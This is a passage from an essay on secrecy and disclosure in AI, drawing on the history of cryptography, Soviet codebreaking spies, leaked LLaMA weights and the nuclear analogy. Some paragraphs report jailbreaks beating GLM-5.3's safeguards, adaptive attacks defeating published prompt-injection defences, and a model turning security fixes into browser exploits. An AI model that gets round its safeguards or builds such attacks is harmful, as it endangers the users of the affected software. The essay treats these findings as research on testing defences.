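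The estimated lag of open-weight models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put it at 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, perhaps by accident, so the shorter estimates probably understate the lag a little.

These lags are far shorter than the 16 years or more for differential cryptanalysis, but they start from a later point. The lag for DES is counted from when IBM's team made its discovery in secret, whereas Raschka counts from a model's release and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company tests a model for three months before releasing it and an open-weight model matches it three months after that, the full lag is six months. But a rival company may also have something better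 than it has published, so a government that gets help from such a company could be less than three months behind.

Catching up in AI is also different from independent rediscovery. Moonshot's engineers can buy access to the leading models and see what they can do. They can read the papers other companies publish, and they could train their own model on a leading model's answers. Cocks and the inventors of RSA had no such help from each other.

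### Computing power as a barrier

Cocks needed one evening and no equipment to invent a public-key cipher, but a company needs many thousands of specialised chips to train a leading AI model. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

A sevenfold shortage of computing need not keep Chinese companies years behind, because followers can manage with less. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 the following January, having trained it with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Moonshot seems to have matched GPT-5 within six months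 with about an eleventh of the computing, although the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.

The barrier is lower still for people who only want to run a model. AISI calculated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which did not get as far. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier.

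Computing power therefore delays rivals by months now, but that could change. American companies are adding chips quickly, and a future method might work only at a scale that nobody else can afford. Followers also depend on leaders more than the outside cryptographers of the 1970s did. If companies stopped selling access to their best models, followers would lose a target to match and a source of training data, and the gap might well widen. This is the best reason to doubt that rediscovery in AI will stay this fast, because the observed lags come from a period when leading companies released most of their models.

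A mathematical result made with AI falls somewhere between the two. The researcher who attacked HAWK needed a very strong model for 60 hours, but anyone can now read the method and use it without that model. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026, and outsiders could probably find them within a year or so, once they have models as good as the unreleased ones. They might find them sooner, because everyone knows from the government's warning that the weaknesses exist.

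### What the spies passed on

Two Soviet spies in codebreaking show how a secret can reach a rival while the public knows nothing about it.

While working at Bletchley Park in 1942 and 1943, John Cairncross took decoded Tunny messages that were due to be destroyed and smuggled them past the guards in his trousers. Codebreakers had read these messages by hand, although some accounts connect them with Colossus. Cairncross left for MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, in June 1943, seven months before the first Colossus reached Bletchley Park. He could have passed on later messages from his new job, but there is no sign that he gave Moscow the design of a machine.

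Britain was already officially sending Moscow some of the same intelligence with its source disguised, including German plans for the attack at Kursk from a message of April 1943. Cairncross also gave Moscow the exact words of messages, which revealed the source.

William Weisband did more lasting damage to codebreaking. From 1945 he worked as a Russian-speaking linguist with the team trying to break Soviet messages at Arlington Hall, the US Army's codebreaking centre in Virginia. He was popular and could go anywhere in the section, though he was not a codebreaker. One colleague remembered Weisband watching him work out a list of Western atomic scientists from a Soviet intelligence message.

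In a memo of February 1948, a Soviet official wrote that Weisband had supplied a year's worth of documents on the American attack, and that Soviet agencies had used them to protect their communications. Two months later the Soviets stopped using the cipher that the Navy's Hiawatha machine was meant to break. The timing suggests that Weisband's documents prompted the change, but there may have been another reason. He could not protect messages the Americans had already collected, and they went on decoding wartime Soviet intelligence messages until 1980 in a project called Venona.

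The FBI identified Weisband in 1950. The government chose not to try him for espionage because a trial might have revealed more about codebreaking, and he went to prison only for failing to appear before a grand jury. The government did not officially tell the American public about Venona until 1995, at least 47 years after Moscow learned of it.

Neither man could have taken a Colossus with him. Even with the drawings, the Soviets would have needed a few thousand valves and engineers who could keep them running. A thief who copies an AI model's weights gets the whole working model, and the owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of LLaMA, its language model, and within about a week somebody had posted a copy online for anyone to download.

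Insiders can also take the knowledge needed to build AI. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China. Like Weisband, Ding had access to secrets through his job.

The spy cases are a better argument for guarding weights closely, and for not assuming that a rival is ignorant, than for giving up on secrecy. A spy gives a secret to one government, which has its own reasons to keep it quiet, while publication gives it to every government and criminal at once. Stolen weights also lose value quickly. If the best models improve as fast as they did in 2026, a stolen model would be no better than a free one within about half a year, and the thief would lack some of the skill needed to train a successor.

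### What a six-month lead is worth

The value of a lead over outside researchers depends on what defenders do with it. The government corrected SHA at least two years before outsiders published the reason, so users could protect themselves in the meantime. IBM had a much longer lead in differential cryptanalysis, but it did not help FEAL's users because nobody warned the cipher's designers.

Suppose a company finds a way to break a widely used form of encryption, and attackers will find the same method six months later. A bank can switch its website to a safe method in four months, and a hospital group needs 18 months because it has many old devices. The time for which each is exposed is

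exposure = delay before starting + time to switch − lead

or zero if the result is negative.

| Organisation | Time to switch | Exposure if it starts at once | Exposure if it starts three months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 4 months | None | 1 month |
| Hospital group | 18 months | 12 months | 15 months |

The lead protects the bank completely if someone tells it promptly. The hospital group is exposed for 12 months even if it starts at once, compared with 18 months if there were no lead. Another two months of secrecy would not help the bank but would cut the hospital group's exposure to 10 months. None of this protects messages that attackers have already recorded.

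Even the best-informed organisations may need longer than the bank. Anthropic and OpenAI are rich and know exactly what the weaknesses are. They plan to switch their critical systems first, but their mid-2027 deadline is almost seven months after their announcement. Most organisations will take much longer.

Software flaws show in more detail how people use a lead. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar hacking skills. When the researchers tested it, simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, though the American government's own testers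 also rated the model highly.

So the head start was about four months. But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody has written a fix and users have installed it, and attackers can use the fix to find the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 a set of Firefox security fixes that the browser's maker had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 per attack. An attacker could read a victim's files and steal saved passwords just by getting the victim to load a web page.

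This is a serious objection to relying on short leads, because defenders may use up the lead repairing flaws. By October 2026 so many critical flaws were coming out that people called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, noted reports that emergency security teams were strained, but thought this looked like the system working. Both could be true, since defenders had more flaws to fix than they could easily handle but would have been worse off if attackers had found them first.

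Replacement cryptographic methods already exist, so officials could tell people to switch without saying what was wrong with the old ones. Software companies usually lack this advantage, because fixing a flaw shows anyone who compares the old and new versions roughly where it was.

### Two earlier theories

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe anticipated much of this in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They asked whether publishing a piece of research would help attackers or defenders more. The answer depends partly on whether attackers would have made the same discovery anyway and whether they have the skill to use it. It also depends on whether defenders can find a good countermeasure and get it to everyone who needs it.

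Shevlane and Dafoe argued that publishing a flaw in computer security often favours defenders, because a company can write one patch and send it to millions of machines. AI researchers had borrowed the habit of disclosure from that field without checking that the same conditions held. If someone publishes a way to generate convincing lies, for example, no software patch can make people less gullible. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore wanted a different policy for each kind of research.

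Their theory fits the cryptography of 2026 fairly well. Anthropic published its attack on HAWK, which nobody was using, but the companies withheld the December weaknesses, which affect systems that will take years to replace. The theory now fits software less well, though they thought disclosure worked best there. A patch still reaches millions of machines, but an attacker with a cheap model can attack them before it arrives.

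In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom separately considered openness about source code, scientific results, data, safety methods, capabilities and goals. He expected more openness to be mostly good in the short term, since more people could use and improve the technology. But he worried that once companies were close to building very powerful AI, openness could let rivals catch up with the leader. A company that is well ahead has time to make its system safe, but if its rivals have drawn level, it may lose the race by slowing down. Bostrom therefore thought that sharing code and science could be dangerous at that stage, while openness about safety methods and goals was probably good in any case.

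We can put his argument in the same terms as the bank and the hospital. A company with a six-month lead can do four months of extra safety work and stay ahead. If the work takes nine months, the company must accept falling behind or persuade its rivals to wait too.

In 2026 leading companies were already keeping their weights and many of their methods secret, but their leads were short. The table of lags may overstate how long a leading company could pause, because it compares closed models only with open-weight ones, and other companies with closed models are closer behind. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found cryptographic weaknesses within the same few months, which suggests that neither was far ahead in that work.

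Bostrom seems to have been right to expect tight competition, but secrecy has not given anyone much room to slow down. Companies' leads might have been even shorter if everyone had published, though there is no way to check. But a company that says it needs secrecy to be careful should be able to show that it uses some of its lead for that purpose.

### Who checks secret work?

GCHQ's Malcolm Williamson doubted his own key exchange method and had very few people to ask about it, whereas outsiders tested the published version for decades. AI safety research needs outside testing even more than cryptography does, because researchers can rarely prove mathematically that a safety method works.

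Defences meant to stop people tricking language models into ignoring their rules are a good example. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. They got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The designers had probably tested honestly, but with attacks that did not adapt to the defence. If they had kept the defences secret, companies might have relied on them until a real attacker tried harder.

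Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed this principle in December when they wrote that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". It applies equally to their own safety claims. A company that reports that an unreleased model is too dangerous to sell, or that it has made the model safe, has a commercial interest in being believed. Outsiders without access cannot tell whether the claim is right. They cannot even reliably say who is ahead, because comparisons such as Raschka's have to leave out private models.

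Open-weight models help to some extent. AISI points out that some kinds of safety research require access to the weights, and anyone can download these models and repeat an experiment on them. But they are months behind the leading companies' own models, so outsiders may not see a new kind of bad behaviour until some time after it appears inside those companies.

Restrictions on research would make checking harder. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that large technology companies and independent experts think such restrictions would hurt national security. The independent experts have less reason to exaggerate than the companies, which have money at stake.

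There is a reasonable case that checking can happen in private. A company can let a few trusted outsiders examine a model without publishing anything that would help an attacker. Some secrecy also makes a test more reliable, as the difference between public and private benchmark questions suggests. The five cryptographers who reviewed Skipjack in 1993 found no serious weakness, and they were right, as far as anyone knows.

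But Skipjack's private reviewers answered only the question they were asked. After the government published the cipher, outsiders soon found how thin its security margin was, using a new technique that also worked on other ciphers. A confidential review is much better than none, especially if the company cannot choose which findings are published, but it's unlikely to attract someone with an unexpected idea.

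### Deleting and preserving models

Tony Sale needed years and the help of elderly engineers to rebuild a Colossus without its drawings. An AI company could delete every copy of a model's weights in an afternoon, and retraining would not recover the same model. Training normally starts from random numbers, and small differences in the order of the data or in the machines' arithmetic add up. Even with perfect records, engineers would probably get a model of similar ability that differed in the details of its behavior.

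Storing the weights costs little in comparison. A two-terabyte model fits on one ordinary hard disk. For the model to be useful later, the company also has to keep the software that runs it and, ideally, the training data and a record of what the engineers did. Someone with only the weights would be in the opposite position to Sale, because they would have the finished model but little idea of how it was made.

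Governments sometimes require companies to delete AI models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection regulator, made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition models trained on users' pictures without proper consent. The commission imposed a similar order on the diet company WW in 2022 over children's data. In 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and asked the court for a much larger remedy, the destruction of language models trained on its articles.

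These cases differ from the burning of the Colossus drawings because deletion is the remedy. If a company could keep a model built from data it had no right to use, it would profit from breaking the rules. However, deleting the model could cause a regulator to lose evidence. If a model has harmed people, investigators may later want to test how it behaved, just as accident investigators examine the wreckage of an aircraft. A court could reduce the loss by ordering the company to stop using the model and having an independent body hold a sealed copy until the case and any appeals are over.

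Some companies have promised to preserve their models. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on older models, users' attachment to them, and the possibility that models have interests of their own. This is more than Britain did for Colossus, but it depends on a young company surviving and not changing its mind. Outsiders also have no obvious way to check that the files are complete.

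Losing an AI model may matter less than the Colossus case suggests. Newer models soon do everything an older one could, at lower cost, so the world would mainly lose history and evidence, and rarely an ability. Keeping dangerous models also creates a safety risk, because every preserved copy could be stolen.

Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't delete them everywhere, since other people will have copies. AISI stresses that the developer then permanently loses the ability to withdraw the model or control who uses it. A company can't undo a deletion or a release, but if it is unsure about a model, it can keep the weights private and decide later.

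### Is AI like the atomic bomb?

People who favour secrecy in AI often compare it to nuclear weapons. Gibbons (2026) traces the spread of this comparison in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended acquiring advanced AI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. In 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Others draw the opposite lesson and want international inspectors to monitor AI, as they do nuclear material.

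The comparison with nuclear weapons has some merit. Many experts think that advanced AI could kill very large numbers of people, and in both fields a few countries are far ahead of the rest. AI also depends on advanced chips, which governments can count and control. These come from a handful of factories, much as bomb material comes from a small number of plants. Gibbons, who is mostly critical of the analogy, thinks it is a helpful warning about giving single individuals too much power. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that others may use to do harm.

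Critics point out that nobody sells nuclear weapons to the public. Gibbons quotes two experts who wrote that the nuclear world has "no comparable analog" to the release of a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve. Hospitals, schools and software companies use the same AI models that worry the security agencies, so keeping AI secret deprives people of much more than keeping bomb designs secret did.

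The physical barriers to nuclear weapons and AI also differ. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, and better ideas have reduced that amount only to a limited extent. If the estimates for GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 are right, the computing needed to match a given AI model fell about elevenfold in less than six months. Export controls on chips can delay a rival, but they have to be tightened as the computing needed falls.

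MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that a bomb design is of limited use without experienced designers. This applies less to AI, because much of a model's skill is in its weights, and a thief who steals the file gets that skill too. The thief lacks only the engineers' skill at training new models.

Even the Manhattan Project's secrecy did not last long. The Soviet Union, helped by its spies, tested a plutonium bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test, and much of that time went into making the plutonium. A government that stole a description of the cryptographic weaknesses found in 2026 might need a great deal of computing power to use them, but it would have no such material to make, so Weisband's case is a closer precedent for those weaknesses than the bomb is.
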